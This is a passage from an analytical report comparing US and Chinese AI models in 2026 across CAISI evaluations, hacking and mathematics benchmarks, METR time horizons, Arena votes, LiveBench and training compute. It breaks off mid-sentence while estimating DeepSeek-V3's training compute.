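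In December 2025, CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking nearly tied with GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge (89.3 percent against 89.8), and slightly beat it on SMT 2025 (93.1 against 91.8). On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40 percent, while GPT-5 scored 73.5.

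The December table also helps in interpreting the result for V4 Pro. Four of its benchmarks reappear in the May 2026 evaluation, and V4 Pro beats GPT-5 on all of them:

- 74 percent against 63 on SWE-Bench Verified
- 90 against 87 on GPQA-Diamond
- 96 against 92 on SMT 2025
- 97 against 92 on OTIS-AIME 2025

Yet CAISI finds V4 Pro and GPT-5 similar overall. If its settings were comparable in both evaluations, the newer and harder tests must have lowered V4 Pro's overall result to GPT-5's level. CAISI's May table has no column for GPT-5, so readers can't check this directly.

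CAISI published its next general evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), in July. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, had released the model on 16 June. CAISI found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which makes the gap about six months. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench it scored 42 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 61 percent. The older Opus 4.6 had scored 60 percent in May.

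The estimated gap fell from eight months in April to six in June, but a change of tests could easily produce a drop of that size. GLM-5.2 was hardly better than V4 Pro on the eight tests that both took. Their scores were within about two points of each other on seven of them. On the eighth, CTF-Archive, GLM-5.2 was seven points ahead, but CAISI had partly estimated V4 Pro's score. Between the two evaluations, CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's weakest tests, which removed abstract reasoning from the suite. It also added ExploitBench, a public hacking test on which GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent against 41 for GPT-5.5, so the changes didn't all favour the Chinese model.

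CAISI has published no general evaluation of a newer Chinese model. Its latest assessment covers only the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, dates that assessment to 17 September. In early December, the publications list of CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), included no later assessment of a Chinese model. CAISI's estimates of the gap in months therefore do not cover Kimi K3, which was clearly stronger than GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index.

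### Objections to CAISI

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which wants American AI to win. When the first DeepSeek evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". The centre has since changed its name, and its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists ensuring US dominance of international standards among its duties. But CAISI also publishes findings that favour Chinese models. It found V4 Pro cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model, on five of seven benchmarks.

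A second objection is that outsiders can't check a secret test. They can't tell whether some PortBench tasks are faulty, or whether the mix of programming languages happens to suit American models. CAISI replies that it committed to its suite in advance and didn't pick benchmarks by their results. This is a good safeguard, but outsiders have to take CAISI's word for it. None of the three tests that showed wide gaps was in the December 2025 table, though this may be because testers have to replace old benchmarks as scores approach 100 percent.

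Test tasks are also harder to keep secret from American companies than from Chinese ones. In its July evaluation, CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers but had to send tasks to the American models through cloud services. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-2, has the same difficulty with closed models. American companies could in principle have seen tasks that Chinese companies had not, and training on them would make the gap look too wide. There is no evidence that any company trained on PortBench tasks this way.

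V4 Pro's hacking score deserves less trust than its other scores because CAISI ran only a sample of the 285 challenges in CTF-Archive and used item response theory to estimate its results on the rest. The resulting 32 percent is V4 Pro's only hacking result among the nine benchmarks, and hacking gets a fifth of the weight. The estimate is plausible, since GLM-5.2 scored 39 percent on the full test two months later.

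CAISI's checks largely rule out a faulty installation of the Chinese models. It used the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. For GLM-5.2, it reproduced two of Z.ai's scores and used Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics tests, without which the results were 5 to 10 percent lower. These checks are weaker evidence that the models were run well on PortBench and CTF-Archive, where a model works through many steps with software tools and can fail because the tools don't suit it. CAISI gave every model the same basic agent software, and it acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers'.

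The hardest objection to answer concerns the choice of domains. Weighting five domains equally still requires somebody to decide what counts as a domain. CAISI's suite gives hacking a fifth of the weight and leaves out vision, while Moonshot AI's list gives vision a third of the weight and leaves out hacking. A security agency has good reasons to care about hacking, but its estimate then measures the abilities that interest a security agency, and other users might reasonably want a different mix.

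### A comparison of public and private benchmarks

A 2026 study posted on a forum tried to measure how keeping a benchmark private affects the gap between open and closed models, using nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. It found open models four to six months behind closed ones on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The gap on both kinds was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Counting only Chinese open models gives nearly the same results from mid-2024 onwards.

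The method sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually at every 5 percent of the score, and measures the time between the first closed model reaching a threshold and the first open model reaching it. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024 and R1 crossed the same ones on 20 January 2025, so each benchmark where this happened contributes a gap of 4.3 months.

This method tends to give longer gaps than matching one model to another. V4 Pro's 46 percent on ARC-AGI-2, for example, would pass several thresholds at once. American models had reached the highest of these about five months earlier and the lower ones eight or nine months earlier. Only the five-month figure describes how far behind V4 Pro was, but the method can also count the longer gaps. The difference between the gaps on public and private tests is therefore more informative than either gap alone.

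Even that difference is uncertain, because the study has only about 110 data points, or six or seven per benchmark, and they are not independent, since one strong release can end the measured lag on many benchmarks at once. The eight private tests include two versions of FrontierMath and two of ARC-AGI, so they come from only six sources. Many benchmarks also lack results for some important models. The analysts had Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether a missing model would probably have crossed a threshold first, and they overruled it in several cases, each time to include a data point.

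Several other features of the data could widen the private gap without any gaming by developers:

- Private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, to keep their tasks away from the developer, and these hosts sometimes serve a slightly faulty version.
- Most benchmarks test more closed models than open ones, which gives the closed side more chances of a lucky score.
- OpenAI has had access to some FrontierMath material, and ARC-AGI tasks have passed through the servers of closed-model companies.
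- Six of the nine public tests rely at least partly on scores that developers or other outsiders submitted, whereas independent testers ran the private ones. The comparison is therefore partly between submitted and independent scores.

The true effect of secrecy is probably smaller than the four months that separate the two averages.

### Harder to game, or just different?

Chinese models would do relatively worse on private tests if developers were gaming the public ones, or if the private tests happened to measure skills in which Chinese models are weaker. The forum study can't separate these explanations because its widest gap is in reasoning, and all three of its reasoning benchmarks are private.

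CAISI's cost analysis contains a better comparison. CAISI looked for an American model that was about as cheap as V4 Pro and not significantly worse on public benchmarks, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. If V4 Pro's public scores were inflated and GPT-5.4 mini's were not, V4 Pro should have fallen behind on the held-out PortBench. Instead, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.4 mini scored 41 percent. Both scored 32 percent on CTF-Archive. The small American model thus shows the same pattern as V4 Pro, with strong results on familiar tests and weak ones on PortBench and CTF-Archive.

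This comparison covers one pair of models on one held-out test, with a margin of several points, and OpenAI may have trained its small model for public benchmarks too. But it counts against the idea that V4 Pro's weakness on PortBench is a sign of unusual gaming of public benchmarks. V4 Pro's widest gap to GPT-5.5 also counts against that idea, because it is on CTF-Archive, which is public. Kimi K2 Thinking's widest gap was also on a public benchmark, Cybench. Chinese models seem to fall behind mainly on long and difficult tasks, whether or not the tasks are secret.

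A cleaner experiment would use one pool of tasks, publish a random half and keep the rest secret. Any model that did much better on the public half would have benefited from its publication. Without results like that, contamination remains a plausible cause of some of the gap between public and private scores, but how much of the gap it causes is unknown.

A model that solves 44 percent of PortBench is worse at that kind of work than one that solves 78 percent, regardless of why they score similarly on other tests. CAISI's estimates of a six-to-eight-month gap are therefore a better guide to how the models compare on demanding technical work in spring 2026 than DeepSeek's or Z.ai's own comparisons. The forum analysts speculate, in a claim that benchmarks can't confirm or rule out, that the gap in real work is even larger, because developers train on the kinds of tasks that are easy to grade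 automatically and even private benchmarks consist largely of those.

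## Gaps in single abilities: hacking, mathematics and long tasks

When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, it took first place in a user-voted ranking of models that build web pages, but it solved fewer than half as many very hard mathematics problems as the best American models. An overall estimate of the gap averages over differences like this, though most users need some abilities far more than others.

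Governments worry most about hacking. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of cyber threats (Uren, 2026). UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) gives a reason to track the lag as well as the ability. Anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it, so the lag is roughly the time defenders have to fix their systems, with help from the best closed models, before attackers can download a model of similar ability.

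### The hacking tests of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment a week after Kimi K3's launch. It uses two tests:

- **ExploitBench**, from Carnegie Mellon University, covers 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the share of milestones it reaches. The most severe outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target.
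- **The Last Ones** simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each attempt has a limit of 100 million tokens.

The table adds the American average on ExploitBench from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
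| Flaws exploited to the most severe outcome, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it six and seven times. The simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so even a complete attack doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

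The assessment is preliminary. Kimi K3's hosting arrangements limited the choice of tests, and its combined hacking rating is based on ExploitBench alone, while the other models' ratings are based on more tests. The testers also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which normally block dangerous requests. This was the right choice for comparing ability, but ordinary customers get less hacking help from those models than the table suggests. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't interfere with the tests.

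The joint assessment doesn't give the gap in months, but CAISI's other results allow a rough estimate. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and Kimi K3 is better than GLM-5.2. In the same report, GPT-5.5, from April, scored 41 percent on ExploitBench, more than Kimi K3's 32 percent. Kimi K3 was therefore probably two and a half to five and a half months behind. The two sets of results aren't perfectly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent in one and 24 percent in the other.

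A lag of a few months produced the 44-point deficit because American models improved so much in the spring. UK AISI says the advances by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April were among the largest it has seen.

### Estimates of the hacking gap in months

UK AISI estimated in July that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. Its estimate for models released between January and September 2025 was six to ten months. The new range combines results from short tasks and simulated networks. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In The Last Ones, a simulated network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but in the simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older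 and not at the frontier when released. The upper end of the range is therefore too low for V4 Pro, though UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

Epoch AI's Cyber ECI is a version of its index that uses cybersecurity tests to put models on one scale. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses it to compare open and closed models. The best open model in October was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, with 160 points. Among closed models, GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March, and in April GPT-5.5 scored 162 and Mythos Preview scored 165.

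The gap of six to seven months appears to run up to October, when Lee and Barry published, but GLM-5.3 came out in mid-August. Counted up to that release, the gap is only about four to five and a half months. The top scores had also risen by October, when Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both had 171 points. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

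GLM-5.3's standing against Western models varies widely between security tests. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai reported a score of 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of work on software vulnerabilities, just above the 83.8 percent of Anthropic's Mythos 5. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that it did worse than Western models on other security tests. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular gave it 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it was still behind the leading models.

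Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, say GLM-5.3 is similar to Mythos Preview at building complete attacks, but it scores five points lower on the Cyber ECI. It is still good enough to be dangerous. In a study described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

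The newest comparison, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), tests the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Neither model completed the hardest network. Mythos 5 came out in June and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, so the gap is four to five months.

Some of the gap in hacking may be deliberate. Moonshot AI reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). For Kimi K3, The Decoder suggests another cause: Moonshot AI trained it on the outputs of American models, which contain little advanced hacking.

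Most of these estimates are between four and seven months, close to the estimates for general ability. CAISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind in hacking, compared with six months overall. Chinese models do score low on the hardest attacks, but those scores don't show that China is unusually far behind in hacking.

### Mathematics

The gap in mathematics depends heavily on how hard the problems are. On the school competition problems in CAISI's tests, the best models from both countries score close to 100 percent, so no gap is visible.

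FrontierMath is much harder. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes 338 original problems written by professional mathematicians. Nearly all the problems are private. A typical one would take a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest would take days. Tiers 1 to 3 contain 295 problems, and Tier 4 contains the 43 hardest.

- On Tiers 1 to 3, Chinese open-weight models were about seven months behind in March 2026, according to Aigazine's report on Epoch AI's data, with a clearer gap on the harder problems.
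- On Tier 4, Kimi K3 solved about 39 percent in July, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved close to 90 percent, as The Decoder reports. With 41 private problems in that tier, this is about 16 problems against 37.

In June, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42 percent of the problems, so these two results come from different versions of the test. But a difference of about 20 problems on Tier 4 is far too large to be due to chance.

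On FrontierMath, scaling01 found that Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model from December 2025. That puts Kimi K3 at least seven months behind on this benchmark, compared with about five months on the ECI as a whole. OpenAI's access to some of the problems can't explain most of the gap on Tier 4, because Anthropic's models also do very well there.

One reason for the weakness may be that few paying customers need research mathematics, so Moonshot AI had little incentive to train for it. Epoch AI also found a lag outside mathematics, with open-weight models about seven months behind on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photos of IKEA furniture being assembled.

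### Long tasks and the time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks several times and fits a curve showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50 percent chance of success.

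According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a human expert two hours. The two hours refer to the expert's working time, and the model usually finishes several times faster.

Because time horizons have grown exponentially, a ratio between two of them converts easily into months:

gap in months = doubling time × log₂(longer horizon / shorter horizon).

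In June 2025, METR put the time horizon of R1-0528, DeepSeek's updated R1, at 31 minutes and that of OpenAI's o3 at 92 minutes. o3's horizon was almost three times as long, a gap of 1.56 doublings. That equals 11 months of progress at METR's original doubling time of seven months, or six months at the doubling time of about four months that scaling01 uses.

The shorter doubling time fits the period better. The American frontier rose from 39 minutes with o1 in December 2024 to 92 minutes with o3 in April 2025, doubling every three and a half months. *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. A trend line through o3 with a four-month doubling time puts R1-0528 nearly eight months behind, including the six weeks between the two models' releases.

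Matching models directly doesn't require a doubling time. The table compares each DeepSeek model with the American models just below and just above it in METR's data.

| DeepSeek model | Release date | Horizon | US model just below | US model just above | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 26 December 2024 | 18 minutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 (18) | o1-preview, September 2024 (22) | 3.4 to 6.2 months |
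| R1 | 20 January 2025 | 27 minutes | o1-preview, September 2024 (22) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version (29) | 3.0 to 4.3 months |
| V3-0324 | 24 March 2025 | 23 minutes | o1-preview, September 2024 (22) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version (29) | 5.0 to 6.3 months |
| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 31 minutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version (29) | o1, December 2024 (39) | 5.7 to 7.2 months |

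DeepSeek was closest with R1 in January 2025 and then fell further behind. The error margins are wide. METR's interval for R1-0528 runs from 13 to 64 minutes, which would put the model anywhere from about six weeks to a year behind. METR also spent only about one working day per model trying to get its best performance, less than it spent on some earlier models, so the Chinese results may be a little too low.

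METR's data are little help in measuring the gap in 2026. The last Chinese model in its update log, which runs to May 2026, is Kimi K2 Thinking from November 2025. As of April, METR had no results for any Chinese model on its current set of tasks, according to the forum user louismegatron. The tasks are also becoming too easy for the best American models, and METR considers any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable.

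Lyptus Research estimated that open models trailed closed ones by 5.7 months in hacking, The Decoder reports. The horizon for hacking had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models could handle tasks about half as long as closed ones could. Such ratios depend on how many tokens a model may use. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when its limit went from two million tokens to ten million.

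Chinese models do worse still on some long office tasks. On *DAYJOB*, the data company Surge AI's test of tax work, an attempt passes only if it meets 95 percent of the marking criteria. The best American model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed on 10.8 percent of attempts. The best Chinese model, Hy4 Preview, passed on 1.6 percent, GLM-5.3 passed on 0.4 percent, and Kimi K3 never passed. Epoch AI also gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, and Mantell and Stewart report that open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined ones.

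Small differences in reliability can produce large differences on long tasks. Suppose one model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and another 98 percent, and neither can correct its mistakes. They would succeed on a ten-step task 90 and 82 percent of the time, and on a 100-step task 37 and 13 percent of the time. A leader that improves quickly might have been at the lower level only a few months ago, so results like Surge AI's don't necessarily mean a gap of years.

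Running a cheaper model more than once could make up for lower reliability. louismegatron calculates that Chinese models could match American ones on METR's older tasks with two attempts and still cost less. If each attempt succeeds half the time and attempts are independent, at least one of two will succeed 75 percent of the time. But a model often fails the same task every time. METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. If "sometimes" means half the time, a second attempt raises the success rate only from 50 to 58 percent. Someone also has to work out which attempt was right, which is easy for code with good tests but hard for a tax return.

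### Where Chinese models are level or ahead

Chinese models do best in coding. Kimi K3 ranked first for web pages on Code Arena: Frontend, where people compare two models' work and vote for the better one. It scored 1,679 points, against 1,631 for Claude Fable 5 and 1,618 for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder, no Chinese model had led that ranking before. If the points work like chess ratings, Kimi K3 would win about 57 percent of direct comparisons with Fable 5.

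Kimi K3 was also at the frontier, together with Fable 5, on KernelBench, which tests how well models write GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on an AI chip. scaling01 considers this skill important because faster kernels make models cheaper to run and speed up research experiments. It is presumably even more valuable to a company that is short of chips.

GLM-5.3 has come close on larger software projects. According to KrASIA, it ranked second to Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a set of difficult engineering tasks. Fable 5 was about two months old when GLM-5.3 came out, so the gap on this test is around two months.

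The previous version, GLM-5.2, was far behind on CAISI's PortBench. Z.ai may have closed most of that gap over the summer, or FrontierSWE may suit its models better. A PortBench result for GLM-5.3 would help show which explanation is right, but CAISI hasn't published one.

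## Popular votes and gaps stated in percent

The *AI Index Report 2026*, published in April by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), says the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed" and puts the remaining gap at 2.7 percent. On 1 May, CAISI put the best Chinese model it had tested eight months behind.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Stanford HAI's 2.7 percent gap comes from Arena, a website where the public votes on models' answers. In Arena's data, a gap of that size equals roughly four or five months. The front-end coding ranking that Kimi K3 led in July also comes from Arena.

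### How Arena turns votes into ratings

On Arena, a user types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer before the site reveals the models' names. Arena's *FAQ* explains that only votes on anonymous answers count towards the ranking, so users can't simply vote for a favourite company.

Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that a user prefers A is

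p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) / 400)).

Arena rates models with the formula from item response theory, expressed in chess-style points and with a rival model in place of the task. This lets it compare two models that voters have never seen side by side. A model with a 100-point lead has a 64 percent chance of winning a vote between the two.

Voters tend to like long, neatly formatted answers, so Arena also calculates ratings with "style control". It adds terms for length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model and estimates their influence from the votes. Suppose A wins 60 percent of its votes against B, which would normally put it 70 points ahead, but A's answers are longer. If length alone would win 55 percent of votes between equally good answers, then length accounts for about half of the lead, and A is roughly 35 points ahead with style control.

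### What voters can judge

Votes have some advantages over benchmarks. The requests are new, so a model can't have memorised the answers, and some, such as requests for advice or a wedding speech, have no answer key. The rating measures which model people prefer for whatever they happen to ask.

Preference is an unreliable guide to correctness, as Stanford HAI acknowledges. Someone who asks for a mathematical proof often can't tell which of two proofs is valid. Many everyday requests are also easy enough for both models to handle well. Suppose two models split the votes evenly on 88 percent of requests, and the stronger one wins every vote on the other 12 percent. The stronger model would win 56 percent of all votes, a lead of about 40 rating points. A model that was slightly better at everything could have the same lead, so readers can't tell the two cases apart from the rating alone.

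On the front-end coding board, voters judge web pages, which are harder to make than chat replies, but they can't see the quality of the code. Chinese models do well there. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4 Flash, a very cheap model, entered that ranking ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. It also reports that V4 Flash is close to Opus 4.8 on tests of complex coding, so the votes and test results are roughly consistent in this case.

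### Complaints about the ranking, and Arena's replies

In April 2025, Willison described *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critique of Arena by Singh and colleagues. One of its main criticisms is that a company can enter several unreleased versions of a model under codenames and publish only the best. Luck then inflates the published rating. If ten versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of ten points, the highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average.

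Singh and colleagues also found that some companies get more of Arena's data than others, and that training on it improves a model's results on Arena-style tests. A model may therefore rate highly partly because it has been adapted to the site. In 2025, critics accused Meta of tuning special versions of Llama 4 for leaderboards, which Meta disputed.

Arena defends the codenamed tests by saying that companies already compare many versions privately, and that its site gives the public a say in which ones they release. A version's score appears in the public ranking only if the company releases that version and it meets Arena's rules. This doesn't really answer the complaint about luck, though votes cast after the release should gradually correct a lucky score. Arena also discloses that it may share anonymised conversations with model developers and that it sells them evaluations, so the companies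 it ranks are also its customers. In its favour, it publishes its rating software and some of its votes, so outsiders can check the calculations.

The private tests could widen or narrow the measured US-China gap, depending on which country's companies use them more. An error of 15 points would turn a 39-point gap into one of 24 or 54 points, which means 53 or 58 percent of the votes for the higher-rated model.

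### Stanford's 2.7 percent

In March 2026, the top American model on Arena was Claude Opus 4.6, with 1,503 points, and the top Chinese model was ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, with 1,464. Stanford HAI evidently divided the 39-point difference by 1,464 to get 2.7 percent. Dividing by 1,503 gives 2.6 percent. Stanford HAI's report also gives a 49-point gap between closed and open models as 3.3 percent in one place and 3.4 percent in another, apparently because it divided by a different model's score each time.

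A bigger problem is that a percentage of an Arena rating has no fixed meaning. The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so the scale has no natural zero. Tunguz (2026), an investor, explains that every model starts at 1,000 points, but Arena could have picked any other number. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would make the gap 1.6 percent and subtracting 1,000 would make it 8.4 percent, but the predicted votes would stay the same. Similarly, 20 °C isn't twice as warm as 10 °C, since the ratio changes when you convert both to Fahrenheit (68 and 50).

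The predicted share of votes is more meaningful. A 39-point lead predicts that users will prefer Claude Opus 4.6 to the Chinese model about 56 percent of the time, which is a small advantage. OpenAI's best model also trailed Anthropic's, by 22 points.

### The earlier figure of 31.6

Press reports often compare the 2.7 percent with a much larger number from 2023. TNW (2026), for example, wrote that the gap had "collapsed" to 2.7 percent from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The larger figures come from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), not from Arena. That report compares the countries' best scores on four benchmarks and dates the gaps to the end of 2023. The table gives them in percentage points.

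| Benchmark | Content | Gap, end of 2023 | Gap, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 17.5 | 0.3 |
| MMMU | Expert questions with images | 13.5 | 8.1 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 24.3 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval | Short programming problems | 31.6 | 3.7 |

The figure to set against 31.6 is therefore 3.7, from the same test a year later.

The gap on Arena also shrank considerably. In May 2023, GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000, as Fortune (2026) reports from Stanford's data. With a lead of at least 300 points, GPT-4 should have won at least 85 percent of the votes between them. By February 2025, DeepSeek's R1 trailed OpenAI's o1 by only five points, 1,400 to 1,405.

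"Effectively closed" describes the result of the catch-up that ended in early 2025. Stanford's own figures show the gap widening again slightly over the following year, from five points to 39, although the two countries' models traded the lead several times.

Even the figure for February 2025 is uncertain. The 2026 report gives a gap of 0.4 percent, but the 2025 report gave 1.7 percent for the same month, with DeepSeek at 1,362 points and the leading model, from Google, at 1,385. The 2026 report uses ratings with style control, which probably explains most of the revision. The revision reduced the gap by about 18 points, nearly half of the 39-point gap that Stanford HAI reported in 2026.

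### Bloomberg's six and three percent

Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, publishes a different percentage. It put the gap at a record low of 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous 12 months, according to TNW's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. China Daily published the next figure in the series, around 3 percent, in October.

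These percentages come from LiveBench, which doesn't use votes. The paper *LiveBench* describes a benchmark that updates its questions frequently to limit contamination and marks answers automatically to avoid the biases of human and AI judges. The scores behind the October figure appear in 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026), a Chinese report on Bloomberg's story. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, from September, scored 81.1, and the best model, from Anthropic, scored 83.4. The difference of 2.3 points is 2.8 percent of either score.

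China Daily's article also mentions Stanford's 2.7 percent, but the two numbers don't confirm each other. Their similarity is a coincidence, because one is a share of marks on a test and the other is a share of an arbitrary rating.

Bloomberg's percentage at least has a definite meaning, because a LiveBench score of zero means no points at all, but it depends on whether one compares points gained or points lost. The Chinese model, V4.1 Flash, lost 18.9 points and the Anthropic model lost 16.6, so V4.1 Flash gained 3 percent fewer points but lost 14 percent more. The second figure is a better guide to reliability, which matters most in work where mistakes have serious consequences.

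The top of the table also looks less even than one would expect from a 3 percent gap. V4.1 Flash ranked sixth, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. Robert Lea, the analyst who wrote Bloomberg's report, cautioned that such rankings change.

### From percent to months

On any test with a maximum score, the percentage gap shrinks as both sides approach the maximum, even if the follower isn't catching up. In the invented example below, each model's odds of answering a question correctly grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) every six months, and the follower is always six months behind.

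| Time | Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap as a percentage of the leader's score | Gap in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 73.1 | 50.0 | 32% | 6 months |
| After 6 months | 88.1 | 73.1 | 17% | 6 months |
| After 12 months | 95.3 | 88.1 | 8% | 6 months |
| After 18 months | 98.2 | 95.3 | 3% | 6 months |

This must account for some of the narrowing on Stanford's four benchmarks, since models from both countries were scoring very high on several of them by the end of 2024. It is a weaker explanation for LiveBench, where the top score is only 83.4. The gap there fell from 15 percent to 3 percent within a year, which means that Chinese models caught up considerably on that test, unless many of the remaining questions are faulty or nearly impossible, which would lower the real maximum.

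Expressing the LiveBench gap in months requires the date on which an American model first scored 81.1 on the same set of questions. The news reports of Bloomberg's figure don't include that date. China Daily quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University as estimating a gap of two to three months, but Zhang was speaking about Chinese models in general and didn't derive the estimate from the 3 percent figure.

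Stanford's Arena data do allow a conversion, in two ways:

- The top American rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, 39 points take about five months.
- In Stanford's chart of the 15 highest-rated models, the American models above Dola-Seed all date from November 2025 or later, and one of them is Gemini 3 Pro, from 18 November. American models had therefore reached Dola-Seed's level about four months before the March ranking.

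Neither conversion is precise, because a difference of a few points would change which models are matched, and the margins of error of many top models overlap. But four or five months is consistent with DeepSeek's own estimate when it released its V4 models in April, which put them three to six months behind the leading systems, according to crypto.news.

That leaves a difference of three or four months between Arena and CAISI. They rated different Chinese models, since DeepSeek V4 Pro came out after Stanford's March data. CAISI's tests also included hacking and other difficult tasks on which Chinese models are weakest, while Arena's voters mostly asked for things that both countries' models do well. Somebody choosing a chatbot for everyday questions in spring 2026 could reasonably have treated the gap as closed, but Arena's ranking was almost irrelevant to a government worried about hacking.

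## Training compute, and the case of DeepSeek-V3 and R1

Benchmarks and votes measure finished models. Another way to compare the two countries is to look at what goes into a model, above all computing power. American companies have far more of it. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's best model, and the published cost of training the model it was built on was under $6 million. Many people concluded that computing power mattered much less than they had thought.

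DeepSeek's cost figure is probably accurate, but it covers only a small part of what the company spent. Training compute is a poor measure of the gap between individual models, though total computing power in the US and China is a somewhat better guide to the gap between the two countries.

### How to estimate training compute

Outsiders can estimate training compute from a model's size and the amount of text it learned from:

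training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each training token. To process a token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

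The word "active" matters for a model like DeepSeek-V3, the base for R1. V3 has 671 billion parameters, most of them in blocks called experts. At most layers, each token goes to eight of 256 experts, plus one that handles every token, so only 37 billion parameters work on any one token. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the amount of training text as 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore

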